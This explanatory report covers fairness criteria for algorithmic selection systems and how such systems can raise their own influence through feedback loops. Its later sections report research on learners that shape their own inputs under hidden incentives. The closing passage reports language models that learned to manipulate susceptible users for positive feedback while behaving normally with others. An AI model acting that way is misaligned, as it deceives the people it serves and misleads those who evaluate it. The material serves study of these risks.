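# Telling self-reinforcing influence apart from statistical bias in algorithmic selection

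## How selection systems work and how they are checked for bias

A selection system is a procedure that scores candidates and decides which to accept, rank higher or act on. Examples include hiring screens, credit scores, tools that allocate police patrols, and language models that organizations use to judge essays or code.

Such systems can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. Suppose two employers use software to screen applications for customer-support jobs. The first employer's software rejects too many good applicants from one group, year after year, but is only ever used for support jobs. It has a *group disparity*, a difference between groups in selection rates, error rates or calibration, which is what "statistical bias" means throughout this report. The second employer's software accepts good applicants at the same rate whatever their group, and the employer extends its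 use to sales jobs, then to promotions, then to layoffs. This system has growing *reach*, the share of relevant decisions that pass through it, and perhaps growing *influence*, which is how much outcomes differ from what they would be without the system or with a stated replacement. The standard checks for bias look for group disparity, and what they can detect depends on where in the system's operation they measure.

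### One cycle of a selection system

The cycle begins with candidates and the operator's records on them. The software cannot distinguish two applicants with identical records, even if one will do well and the other will not. As Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set up the problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, the software can at best estimate what fraction of people with a given record have the property of interest, and this estimate is the score.

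The operator then sets a threshold, accepts everyone whose score exceeds it, and rejects the rest. A higher threshold admits fewer unsuitable people but also rejects more suitable ones. In courts and hospitals, the score usually goes to a judge or doctor, who may overrule it, so the decision depends on both the score and that person's judgment.

The operator learns the outcome later, often much later. An employer knows after a year whether a new hire stayed and did the job well, and a bank knows after several years whether a borrower repaid. The operator adds these cases to its records, fits a new model to them, and uses that model on the next round of candidates.

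### A two-group example

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for support jobs. The screen gives each applicant a score of 0.75 or 0.25, which is meant to be the probability that they would do the job well for a year. The employer accepts everyone who scores 0.75. Suppose also that the employer knows how every applicant would have done, including those it rejected, although no real employer could know this. An applicant is "qualified" here if they would have done the job well.

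| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected (score 0.75) | 60 | 48 |
| Qualified among the selected | 45 | 36 |
| Rejected (score 0.25) | 40 | 52 |
| Qualified among the rejected | 10 | 13 |
| Qualified in total | 55 | 49 |

The **impact ratio** is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Group B's rate is 48% and group A's is 60%, so the ratio is 0.80. It is the usual measure of disparate impact, which is a disproportionate adverse effect on a group, whether or not anyone intended it. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools (AGORA, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*) use this definition and a variant that compares scoring rates instead. The 0.80 benchmark comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the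 highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The screen in the table is exactly at this threshold, and one fewer acceptance in group B would lower its ratio to 0.78.

An auditor can compute the ratio on the day the employer decides, because it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. It does not measure whether the employer picked the right people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that equal selection rates allow an employer to choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and that requiring equal rates can rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, a perfect screen would accept 55 people from A and 49 from B, for a ratio of 0.89, which is comfortably above the benchmark but short of parity.

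Hardt and his co-authors proposed **equal opportunity** instead, which requires equal selection rates across groups among qualified applicants. The screen accepts 45 of 55 qualified applicants in group A (82%) and 36 of 49 in group B (73%), so it fails the test by about eight percentage points. A stricter version, *equalized odds*, also requires equal selection rates among unqualified applicants. The screen favors A here too, accepting 15 of 45 unqualified applicants in A (33%) and 12 of 51 in B (24%). To calculate these rates, an auditor needs the decision, group and outcome for each applicant, including the qualified people the employer rejected, who appear in the table's fifth row (10 in A and 13 in B).

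**Calibration** concerns the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, among cases given score p, a fraction p have the predicted outcome. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 people with a score of 0.6, about 60 should turn out positive. The screen in the table is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Among applicants with a score of 0.75, 45 of 60 in group A and 36 of 48 in group B are qualified, or 75% in each group. Among those with 0.25, 10 of 40 in group A and 13 of 52 in group B are qualified, or 25% in each. This matters in practice because if 80% of applicants with a score of 0.75 were qualified in one group and 65% in the other, anyone who used the scores would have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

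This check needs the most data of the three, because it requires the score, group and outcome of people at every score level, including those below the threshold. Knowing how many of the accepted people did well is not enough. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that applying a single threshold even to scores that are perfectly calibrated in each group generally yields decisions whose meaning differs by group. The table does not show this because it has only two scores. Suppose instead that half of group A's accepted applicants had a score of 0.9 and half had 0.6, while in group B one quarter had 0.9 and three quarters had 0.6. Then 75% of A's accepted applicants would be qualified and 67.5% of B's, even though the scores were perfectly calibrated in both groups.

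### Why the criteria conflict

The same screen, on the same applicants, therefore passes for calibration, fails for equal opportunity and is borderline for disparate impact. The best-known real dispute also involved measures that gave different results. It concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims.

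Her explanation is an identity that holds for any table of yes-or-no decisions and outcomes:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome. PPV is the share of selected people who have the outcome. FPR is the share of people without the outcome who are selected, and FNR is the share of people with it who are not. For group A the right-hand side is 55/45 × 25/75 × 45/55, which gives the 33% found above. For group B it is 49/51 × 25/75 × 36/49, which gives 24%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless prediction is perfect. In Broward County p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so FPR, FNR or both had to differ at any threshold where the high-risk label was equally reliable for the two groups.

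Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores. A score that is calibrated within each group can have the same average for qualified people in both groups, and the same average for unqualified people in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A score can nearly meet all these conditions only if the data nearly fit one of those two cases.

This happens because calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so any score given to unqualified people is missing from the qualified ones. In the table, this misplaced score totals 18.75 points in each group. Group A has 55 qualified people, so their average shortfall is 0.34, while group B has 49, so theirs is 0.38. The average surplus among unqualified people is 0.42 in group A and 0.37 in group B. The groups can match on both averages only if they have the same proportion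 of qualified people or if no score is misplaced.

Equal opportunity alone is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the qualified, and Pleiss and colleagues showed that a system can meet one such constraint and stay calibrated. To do this, the operator takes the group whose members fare better and replaces a random share of their scores with the group's average. In the table, equalizing the average shortfall among the qualified would mean giving a score of 0.55 to about 38 of group A's 100 applicants, chosen at random. Pleiss and colleagues concede that most practitioners would object to this method.

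An employer could also leave the scores unchanged and accept more people from group B. Accepting 16 of its applicants who scored 0.25 would add about 4 qualified people and raise the acceptance rate among B's qualified applicants to 40 of 49, matching A's. But only 62.5% of the people accepted from B (40 of 64) would then be qualified, compared with 75% for A. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes the same drawback for full equality of error rates, which makes a favorable decision better evidence about members of one group than about members of the other.

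Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the conflict between fairness criteria to equal selection rates. They show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these three criteria: equal score distributions overall, equal score distributions among people with the same outcome, and equal meaning of each score. They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, because if the data of two groups differ at all, some further comparison will show a difference, even where the base rates are equal. Passing a list of tests is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. However, the comparison that fails may be one that nobody has a reason to care about, and their analysis shows that the worst remaining difference shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen criteria.

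In the other paper, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question the assumption that base rates are fixed. They model people who decide whether to comply with a rule knowing how the system will classify them. A person complies when the cost of doing so is no greater than the stakes of the decision multiplied by the gap between the selection rates of compliers and non-compliers. An institution can therefore equalize the error rates, then adjust the stakes until both groups comply equally often, which removes the conflict between fairness criteria. However, the same decision may then have to carry different consequences for different groups. Suppose that compliance costs one unit more throughout one group, and that the system selects 80% of compliers and 30% of non-compliers. The stakes would have to be two units higher for that group. This result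 does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which always made an exception for equal base rates. The remedy suits tax compliance much better than criminal records, because incentives cannot change an existing record.

Equalizing base rates only in the data is easier but less trustworthy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but they still found a disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to comparable applicants from different groups.

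### Missing outcomes, and outcomes that the system changes

The table includes how rejected applicants would have done, but in practice an employer has only *selective labels*, outcomes observed only for the candidates the system accepted. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as evaluating a decision system with data collected under that same system. The standard example, used in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), is pretrial release, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released the defendant. The judge may also have acted on something missing from the records, so released and detained defendants with the same file may differ. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that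 some kinds of case may have no observed outcomes at all, because decision-makers always turn them down. The employer in the table would know that 45 of 60 hires from group A and 36 of 48 from group B did well, but could not fill in the last two rows, the qualified among the rejected and the qualified in total. The share of qualified applicants it accepted could be anywhere from 53% to 100% for group A and from 41% to 100% for group B.

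*Performativity* is the effect of a deployed prediction on the data or outcomes it predicts. The outcome is recorded, but the system helped produce it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives one example of a prediction that helps make itself true and one of a prediction that makes itself false. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. In the hiring case, a manager who gives the best mentors to the recruits with the highest scores will later find that high scores correlated with good performance, and the employer will train its next model on that record. An operator can reduce its prediction errors by fitting its model to people as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning,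 or by moving people toward more predictable behaviour, which they call steering.

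## What it means for a system to increase its own influence

In the mentoring example, how much the scores contribute to the recruits' performance depends on how the same recruits would have done without them. Influence is a comparison of this kind:

influence = the average difference between each outcome with the system and the same outcome under a stated baseline

How much influence a system has depends on the baseline, which might be the employer's own recruiters, a rival's software or a lottery. A hiring screen that copies the recruiters' judgment almost exactly has little influence compared with the recruiters but a great deal compared with a lottery.

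Reach, the share of decisions that pass through a system, is simpler to measure than influence because it only requires counting. Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications a year and sends 400 of them through a screen that agrees with its recruiters 90% of the time. The screen's reach is 40%, but it changes only 40 decisions, so its influence relative to the recruiters' decisions is 4%. A second screen that handles 100 applications and disagrees with the recruiters on half of them has a reach of 10% and an influence of 5%. In simple cases like these, influence is reach multiplied by the share of handled decisions that the system changes. This product underestimates influence if the system also affects people who never pass through it, such as applicants to other employers who rewrite their CVs in the style it rewards.

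*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a workplace where a recommender system's reach differs from its influence. Since 2023, recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, have seen a list of recommended candidates when they start work on a vacancy, before they search the CV database themselves. They can ignore the list. It appeared on the screen for all 58,765 jobs in the study, so its reach in that sense was 100%, but it can hardly have mattered on the jobs where the recruiter skipped it. Comparing those jobs with the others would not measure influence either, because recruiters often chose whether to consult the list based on the job's industry and how hard it was to fill.

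### What an operator could do

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a related quantity. *Performative power* is the largest average change that a system's operator could cause in a population by changing the system:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who deal with the system, and F is the set of changes the operator could make to it. For each person u, z(u) is their data as things stand, and z_f(u) is their data if the operator made change f. The function dist is the distance between the two, E is the expected value, and "sup" is the largest average distance that any change in F could produce (or approach).

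Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, and we measure the hours each spends preparing. If the employer added a skills test, every applicant would spend 2 more hours, an average change of 2. If it asked for a language certificate instead, 10 applicants would spend 30 more hours each, an average change of 3. If the employer has no other options, its performative power is the larger average, 3 hours, even if it never makes either change. The known effect of any one change gives a lower bound on performative power, and methods for estimating it are based on this bound.

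Hardt and colleagues prove that the most accuracy an operator can gain by steering people, rather than only learning, is proportional to P, so an operator with little power has little reason to steer.

Performative power describes a single moment, so it can be high without growing. A video service that could shift its viewers' habits by an hour a day, both this year and in five years, has great power that isn't growing. A hiring tool that spreads from 1% to 5% of a town's employers may have little power throughout and still be growing because of its own decisions. Even at a single moment, power differs from influence because power depends on what the operator could do. A service that lists videos by date has no influence compared with any other list by date, but its operator could change what people watch by reordering the list.

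### Three conditions for an influence loop

An *influence loop* is a causal cycle in which a system's decisions raise its own later influence. Three conditions must hold:

1. The system's decisions change some variable, such as its training data, the pool of applicants or the managers' trust in it.
2. That variable raises the system's later influence.
3. Cutting the path would lower the system's later influence.

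Cutting the path means holding the variable at the value it would have had without the system's decisions, while leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose managers like the people a screen has picked for support jobs, and the employer then extends the screen to sales jobs. This is an influence loop if the employer would not have extended the screen had the managers never seen those hires. If head office had already signed a contract covering every department, the managers' approval made no difference and there is no loop, even though approval usually leads to wider use.

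A system raises its own influence if that influence is higher than it would be with the path from its past decisions to its current influence cut, even if it is no higher than last year. For example, a system may lose some users every year and win back the same number because of its past decisions. Its influence stays flat, but would fall if the path were cut.

The literature on algorithmic fairness has mostly sorted feedback loops differently. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five loops by what the system's decision changes.

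| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | People with foreign accents give up on a speech recognizer that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What people are actually like | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the records show about people | A borrower who repays a loan gets a better credit score |
| ML model | The data used to retrain or test the model | A lender learns who repays only among people it lent to |
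| Outcome | The outcome that the system predicted | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

Pagan and colleagues link each loop to a kind of bias. Sampling and ML model loops can make the data unrepresentative of the population, individual loops can create real differences between groups, and feature and outcome loops can make the records less accurate for some people than for others. They do not link the loops to the system's own influence, and none of the five loops implies that this influence grows. Any of them can be part of an influence loop if what the decision changes also gives the system more influence later.

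Feedback can also reduce bias. In one simulation, a recommender starts out underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation yields accurate information about the user, and after 50,000 steps the error has almost disappeared.

### Training data and the composition of the population

A bank that retrains its model on the loans it granted has an ML model loop. This loop increases the model's influence only if the new data lead the bank to use the model more, or lead the model to depart further from what loan officers would have decided. Suppose the bank sends 30% of applications to a loan officer because the model is unsure about them. After each retraining, the model makes fewer mistakes on the kinds of borrower it already accepts. The bank sees fewer defaults and cuts the loan officer's share to 10%, so the model now decides 90% of applications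 instead of 70%.

To tell whether this is an influence loop, we need to know what the bank would have done with data that did not depend on the model's decisions. Pagan and colleagues point out that there is no ML model loop if the same cases enter the records whatever the system decides. Suppose the bank could have bought repayment histories for a cross-section of all applicants. If it would still have cut the loan officer's share by as much, retraining on its own loans did not raise the model's influence.

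Jobindex's recommender meets some of the conditions for increasing its own influence. The company trained it on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, and does not find out who gets the job. Over the 27 months of the study, recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates, of whom 15% replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not reply. If the company retrains on replies from people whom the recommender itself brought to a recruiter's attention, the recommender's choices will shape its next version. The recommender's influence would grow only if recruiters then relied on its recommendations more often or followed them more closely.

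A second route is a change in who uses the platform, and this too can form a feedback loop without increasing the system's influence. Pagan and colleagues simulate a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one of them less interested in a certain item than the other. Users who do not get a recommendation leave, and the newcomers who replace them come from each group in proportion to its current share of the platform. After 10,000 steps the less interested group has shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stays near that level. The platform still has 1,000 users, so the recommender's reach has not changed. Its influence may even have fallen, since the remaining users are the ones most likely to have wanted the item anyway.

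A change in the population raises a system's influence only if the people who stay or arrive make the system harder to do without. In hiring, this could happen through what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feature loop, in which people change what their records show, but not what they are like, to get a better decision. Applicants learn what a screening system rewards and write their CVs accordingly, while those who cannot do so stop applying. The CVs become so alike that recruiters can no longer tell them apart by reading, so the employer leaves more of the first round to the system.

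Influence can also grow while reach stays the same. In another of the simulations, recommendations cause lasting shifts in users' interest in the item, and these shifts accumulate. Suppose each recommendation moves a user's interest one tenth of the way toward 1. A user who starts at 0.60 will be at 0.64 after one recommendation and 0.74 after four. Without the recommender, the user would have stayed at 0.60, so the recommender's effect has grown from 0.04 to 0.14. If the user's interest returned to 0.60 before each new recommendation, the effect would stay at 0.04.

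### Deference and delegated authority

Pagan and colleagues describe a pipeline with a rule that turns predictions into decisions, but none of their five feedback loops runs through that rule. When a person makes the final decision, the rule depends on how much that person follows the system. If they start to follow it more, the system's influence can grow even if the model, the data and the applicants stay the same.

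*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people follow recommendations in a task that resembles résumé screening. The study had usable data from 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two White and two non-White candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants first chose without recommendations, then with recommendations that the researchers had made up and presented as the output of an AI system.

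For high-status jobs, the probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates was 49% without recommendations. It rose to 90% when the supposed AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White ones, a shift of about 40 percentage points in either direction. For low-status jobs, the shifts were 43 points toward White candidates and 28 points away from them. When the recommendations favored one group less heavily, participants' choices favored that group about as much as the recommendations did. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

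This measures influence in the sense defined above, with the same people working alone as the baseline. Practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the change, even though the scenario without recommendations always came first, because participants who later saw even-handed recommendations for high-status jobs still favored White candidates 49% of the time. A more serious limitation is that the candidates were so evenly matched that following the recommendation didn't mean choosing someone worse, and nobody was really hired. Recruiters who can see that one candidate is better, and who will have to work with the person they choose, may well defer less.

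The experiment also provides no evidence that the system's influence grew. Participants completed four scenarios and never learned how their choices turned out. In an influence loop, the system's past selections make people more willing to follow later ones. For example, a recruiter might see a few recommended candidates do well and begin to skim the other résumés. There is some evidence that people put in less effort when they can rely on a good system. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. Showing a loop would require following the same recruiters over months and varying what they learned about earlier hires.

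Unlike deference, which is a habit, delegated authority is a rule. An employer delegates when it lets recommendations take effect unless someone objects, or when it gives the screen a new kind of decision, such as promotions. The system's own output may affect the decision to delegate. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of the leanings of language models on workplace questions, found that the models uniformly favored AI-assisted hiring. It advises organizations not to rely on a language model's own assessment when deciding whether to adopt AI in hiring. The study does not establish that any employer acted on the models' advice. If an employer did so but bought a different company's product, the advice would have increased the use of AI in hiring without increasing the influence of the model that gave it.

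### Competition for users

When people choose between systems, their choices also determine which system gets their data. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models several predictors that serve a stream of users. Each user picks one predictor, which then adds that user's case to its training data. A parameter α sets how well users can tell which predictors are correct about them. At α = 0, users choose at random. At α = 2, they are e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick a given correct predictor as a given incorrect one.

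Better predictions attract more users, whose data improve the predictions further. In the simulations, this feedback led the predictors to specialize rather than one taking over. A predictor that happened to start out slightly better for one kind of user attracted more of those users, improved for them and fell behind on everyone else. When four neural networks competed to recognize five hand postures, three came to favor a single posture each and the fourth favored two. On data about adults' incomes, some predictors specialized in men and others in women. Each predictor was less accurate on the population as a whole than it was without competition.

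When a predictor specializes, its past wins bring it more users within its niche, which is the pattern of an influence loop. The same process makes it less attractive outside the niche, which limits its growth. Users were sometimes best served by an intermediate number of competitors (16 in one experiment), because with too few they had little choice and with too many each predictor had too little data.

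Ginart and colleagues gave all the predictors the same learning algorithm and the same amount of starting data, so their model is poorly suited to showing whether a firm with a head start would extend its lead. They cite a model by Dong and colleagues (2019) in which competition between two firms for data tends toward monopoly and harms consumers. That model treats the learning algorithms as black boxes whose performance follows standard error rates, whereas Ginart and colleagues simulate how particular algorithms respond to the users they attract. Which result applies to a real market probably depends on how much its users differ. If a hiring screen needs much the same information about every applicant, more data about any applicants will improve its predictions for all of them, and a head start will matter more.

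To isolate the effect of competition, Ginart and colleagues ran a second version of each simulation in which the winning predictor received a randomly drawn case instead of the case of the user who chose it. Who chooses a predictor then no longer affects what kind of data it learns from, but a predictor chosen by more users still gets more data. Removing that effect too would require giving every predictor the same number of cases, however many users chose it.

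Competition also limits performative power. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, people change their behavior to satisfy a system only as long as the burden of doing so is smaller than their surplus, which is how much more the service is worth to them than their next best option. The operator's power is at most proportional to that surplus. If a service is worth 100 to a user and a rival's is worth 90, the user will accept a burden of at most 10. If the rival closes and the next best option is worth 40, the limit rises to 60, and the ceiling on the operator's power is six times as high. When two firms offer perfect substitutes and neither will run at a loss, their power falls to zero in equilibrium. A system that wins users from its rivals until they close therefore gains reach and also removes the options that limited its operator's power.

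### A model of growing reach

All four routes can lead to wider use, and a one-line model shows how such growth would look. Let s be the system's reach, and let each round of decisions change it as follows:

s(t+1) = s + g·s·(1 − s)

The gain is proportional to s because only decisions that pass through the system can help it spread, and to 1 − s because the system can only take over decisions it doesn't already handle. The constant g is the strength of the loop. With g = 0.5 and a starting reach of 10%, the first round adds 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 4.5 percentage points. Growth is fastest when reach is about half, and after ten rounds the system handles 95% of decisions.

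The table compares this with an outside mandate that adds 7.3 points a round, and with the same loop cut after the second round.

| Reach (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence loop, g = 0.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 39.2 |
| Outside mandate | 10 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Loop cut after round 2 | 10 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Measuring reach only at the start and after four rounds would not distinguish the loop from the mandate. Measuring every round would help with these two, but a government could also phase in a mandate along exactly the curve in the top row. Loops and mandates respond differently to interventions. Cutting the loop after round 2 lowers reach in round 4 by 18.5 points, but would not change reach under a mandate. Raising the starting reach from 10% to 11% would raise the final reach by one point under the mandate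 and by almost three points under the loop.

In the model, the loop can also operate without reach growing. Suppose that in each round a tenth of the decisions handled by the system go back to people. Reach then settles at 80%, where the loop adds 8 points a round and the returned decisions subtract 8. Pagan and colleagues point out more generally that a reinforcing loop need not grow without limit, since effects such as saturation can stop its growth, so they prefer to ask where a system settles.

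A system's influence can shrink even as its reach grows. If the system changes one in ten of the decisions it handles, its influence grows from 1% to 3.9% over the model's four rounds. But if the employers who adopt it later have recruiters who would have made nearly the same choices, the share of handled decisions that it changes might fall from one in ten to one in fifty. Its influence would then fall from 1% to 0.8%, while its reach almost quadrupled.

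### Hard cases

A system can increase its own influence through independently shown quality. Suppose an employer randomly assigns vacancies to an algorithmic screen or to its recruiters, finds that the screen's hires stay longer and perform better, and extends the screen to every department. This is an influence loop, because the screen's decisions produced the evidence and the employer would not have extended the screen without it. There is nothing wrong with this loop. The employer would have dropped a bad screen that did worse than the recruiters, so the strength of the loop depends on quality and can be negative. If the employer had tested the screen only on old applications with known outcomes, there would be no loop, because the screen would have made no live decisions for its growth to depend on.

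Even good evidence supports only the use that someone tested. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a randomized study by Jabarian and Henkel in which an AI voice system interviewed applicants while human recruiters evaluated them and decided whom to hire. The study tracked applicants' job offers, retention and productivity. According to the review, it provides strong causal evidence about interviewing in that setting but no evidence for automating the final selection. An employer that cited the study to justify letting software choose whom to hire would be expanding the system's influence based on evidence about a different task.

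*Growth justified only by outcomes that the system selected.* The screen in the earlier two-group example accepted 108 people, of whom 81 did well. An employer that sees this 75% success rate may extend the screen to sales jobs without knowing how the 92 people the screen rejected would have done. If 23 of them would have done well, as in the example, the screen is useful. If 69 would have, it is no better than choosing at random, and if all 92 would have, it is worse. The employer sees the same success rate in all three cases, so this too is an influence loop, and it can expand the use of a screen whether or not the screen is useful.

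Some evidence falls between these two cases. The same review cites a study of 15 service-sector firms (Hoffman et al., 2018), where managers who appeared to make more exceptions in hiring had worse hires on average. A firm might reasonably respond by limiting managers' discretion, which would give its hiring test more influence. Comparing managers is more informative than looking only at the test's picks, because it includes people hired as exceptions. But it still omits everyone who was turned away, and managers who make many exceptions may have had weaker applicants to begin with.

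If a law requires every employer to use a certain hiring screen, the screen's influence may grow enormously without any influence loop, because its decisions played no part in the change. But if legislators chose the screen because of its record with earlier applicants, its decisions did help increase its influence, by way of the legislature. The test is whether legislators would have chosen the same screen without seeing that record.

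Suppose that an employer uses a screen only for its support jobs. The screen rejects too many good applicants from group B, fewer people from B apply the next year, and the screen gets worse at judging them because it has less data. This is a *disparity loop*, a causal cycle in which a system's decisions widen a later group disparity. There may also be an influence loop, even though the screen's reach is constant, because its growing number of errors may mean that it departs more and more from what recruiters would have done. Suppose that in the first year it changes 20 of the 200 decisions recruiters would have made, 10 in each group. If three years later it still changes 20, but 4 in group A and 16 in group B, the disparity may have grown while the influence has not. If it instead changes 10 in group A and 30 in group B, its influence has doubled from 10% to 20%, although the employer still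 uses it for the same jobs.

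## Whether the system has to aim at more influence

None of the three conditions for an influence loop requires a motive. A credit score calculated by adding up a few dozen numbers can meet all three, although nothing in it represents its own future use.

Systems that gain influence can differ in whether they aim at it. Suppose that employers use a hiring screen for more jobs every year. The growth may be a side effect, because managers happen to like the people the screen picks. Or the developer's training process may reward growth without anyone intending it. If the developer keeps whichever version recruiters overrule least often, this favors accurate versions, but also versions that get recruiters to defer. Or the screen may represent its own wider use as a goal and choose applicants partly to bring that about. Only a fairly capable system, such as a language model, could do this.

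### Selection without a goal

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, uses a toy simulation to show how a trait can spread because it scores well, without any goal. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value, which represents its effect in the world. Models with better scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its score is positive and its value is negative, but nothing in the simulation plans or deceives.

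If ρ is the correlation between score and value, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π. With no correlation, the share is 25%, and selection on test scores raised it to about 35%. With perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs to select. Deceptive beliefs became more common only because the test could not distinguish them from good ones.

### Hidden incentives

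In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when training rewards a change that nobody asked for. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system's own behavior causes in its input data. Steering, described earlier, causes such a shift. For example, a news recommender whose operator scores it on predicting clicks can make its users easier to predict. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

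An incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. If a recommender learns only from the current click, the incentive to drive away unpredictable users may stay hidden, even though doing so would improve its later performance.

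An incentive to change the data can also be an incentive to gain influence, though it is not always one. Suppose a developer scores a hiring screen on how often recruiters' final decisions match its recommendations, and they match 80% of the time. If recruiters begin to copy the screen's recommendations on a fifth of applications and judge the rest as before, the match rate rises to 84%. The screen then has more influence and a higher score, although its recommendations are no better.

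Krueger and colleagues kept their two tests very simple so that a learner with a revealed incentive would almost certainly act on it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Under squared error, predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss in the next round. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

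In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

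Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Adding a second layer of training, called population-based training, revealed the incentive. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still adjusts only to its current reward, but one that has improved its own circumstances does better at the next comparison and so gets copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons led to more failures. The reward stayed the same throughout. A company does something similar by hand when it tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.

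Cooperation appears partly because the second layer works over a longer period. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying step with a method that maximized total reward over several rounds, cooperation appeared, and it disappeared when they shortened the period to one round. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every round. The researchers suspect that a correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too and is receiving the benefit of that earlier choice, so cooperation looks more rewarding than it is.

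Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without a second layer. When it started with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and its first round followed cooperation, it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Without a setup of this kind, it always defected.

The researchers also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. In most settings it reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with 10 learners and a comparison every round, cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

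They then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them more. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster and shifted the interests further overall. It caused less change than ordinary training at accuracies below 60% and more at accuracies above that. Context swapping did not help here.

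Users' interests also drifted as a side effect of ordinary training, because the researchers had built drift into the simulation. Revealing the incentive increased the drift. Someone who saw only the drifting users would have had to run both training methods to tell which one had produced the drift.

### Tests on language models

Language models trained on people's approval can also gain more of it by changing those people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models that learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. Even when only a very small minority of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognize them and behave normally with everyone else. The models' reasoning, recorded in a private scratchpad, showed some signs of deliberate strategy, but more often it justified whatever training had rewarded. This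 is more consistent with training that unintentionally rewarded manipulation than with models that had a goal of influencing users.

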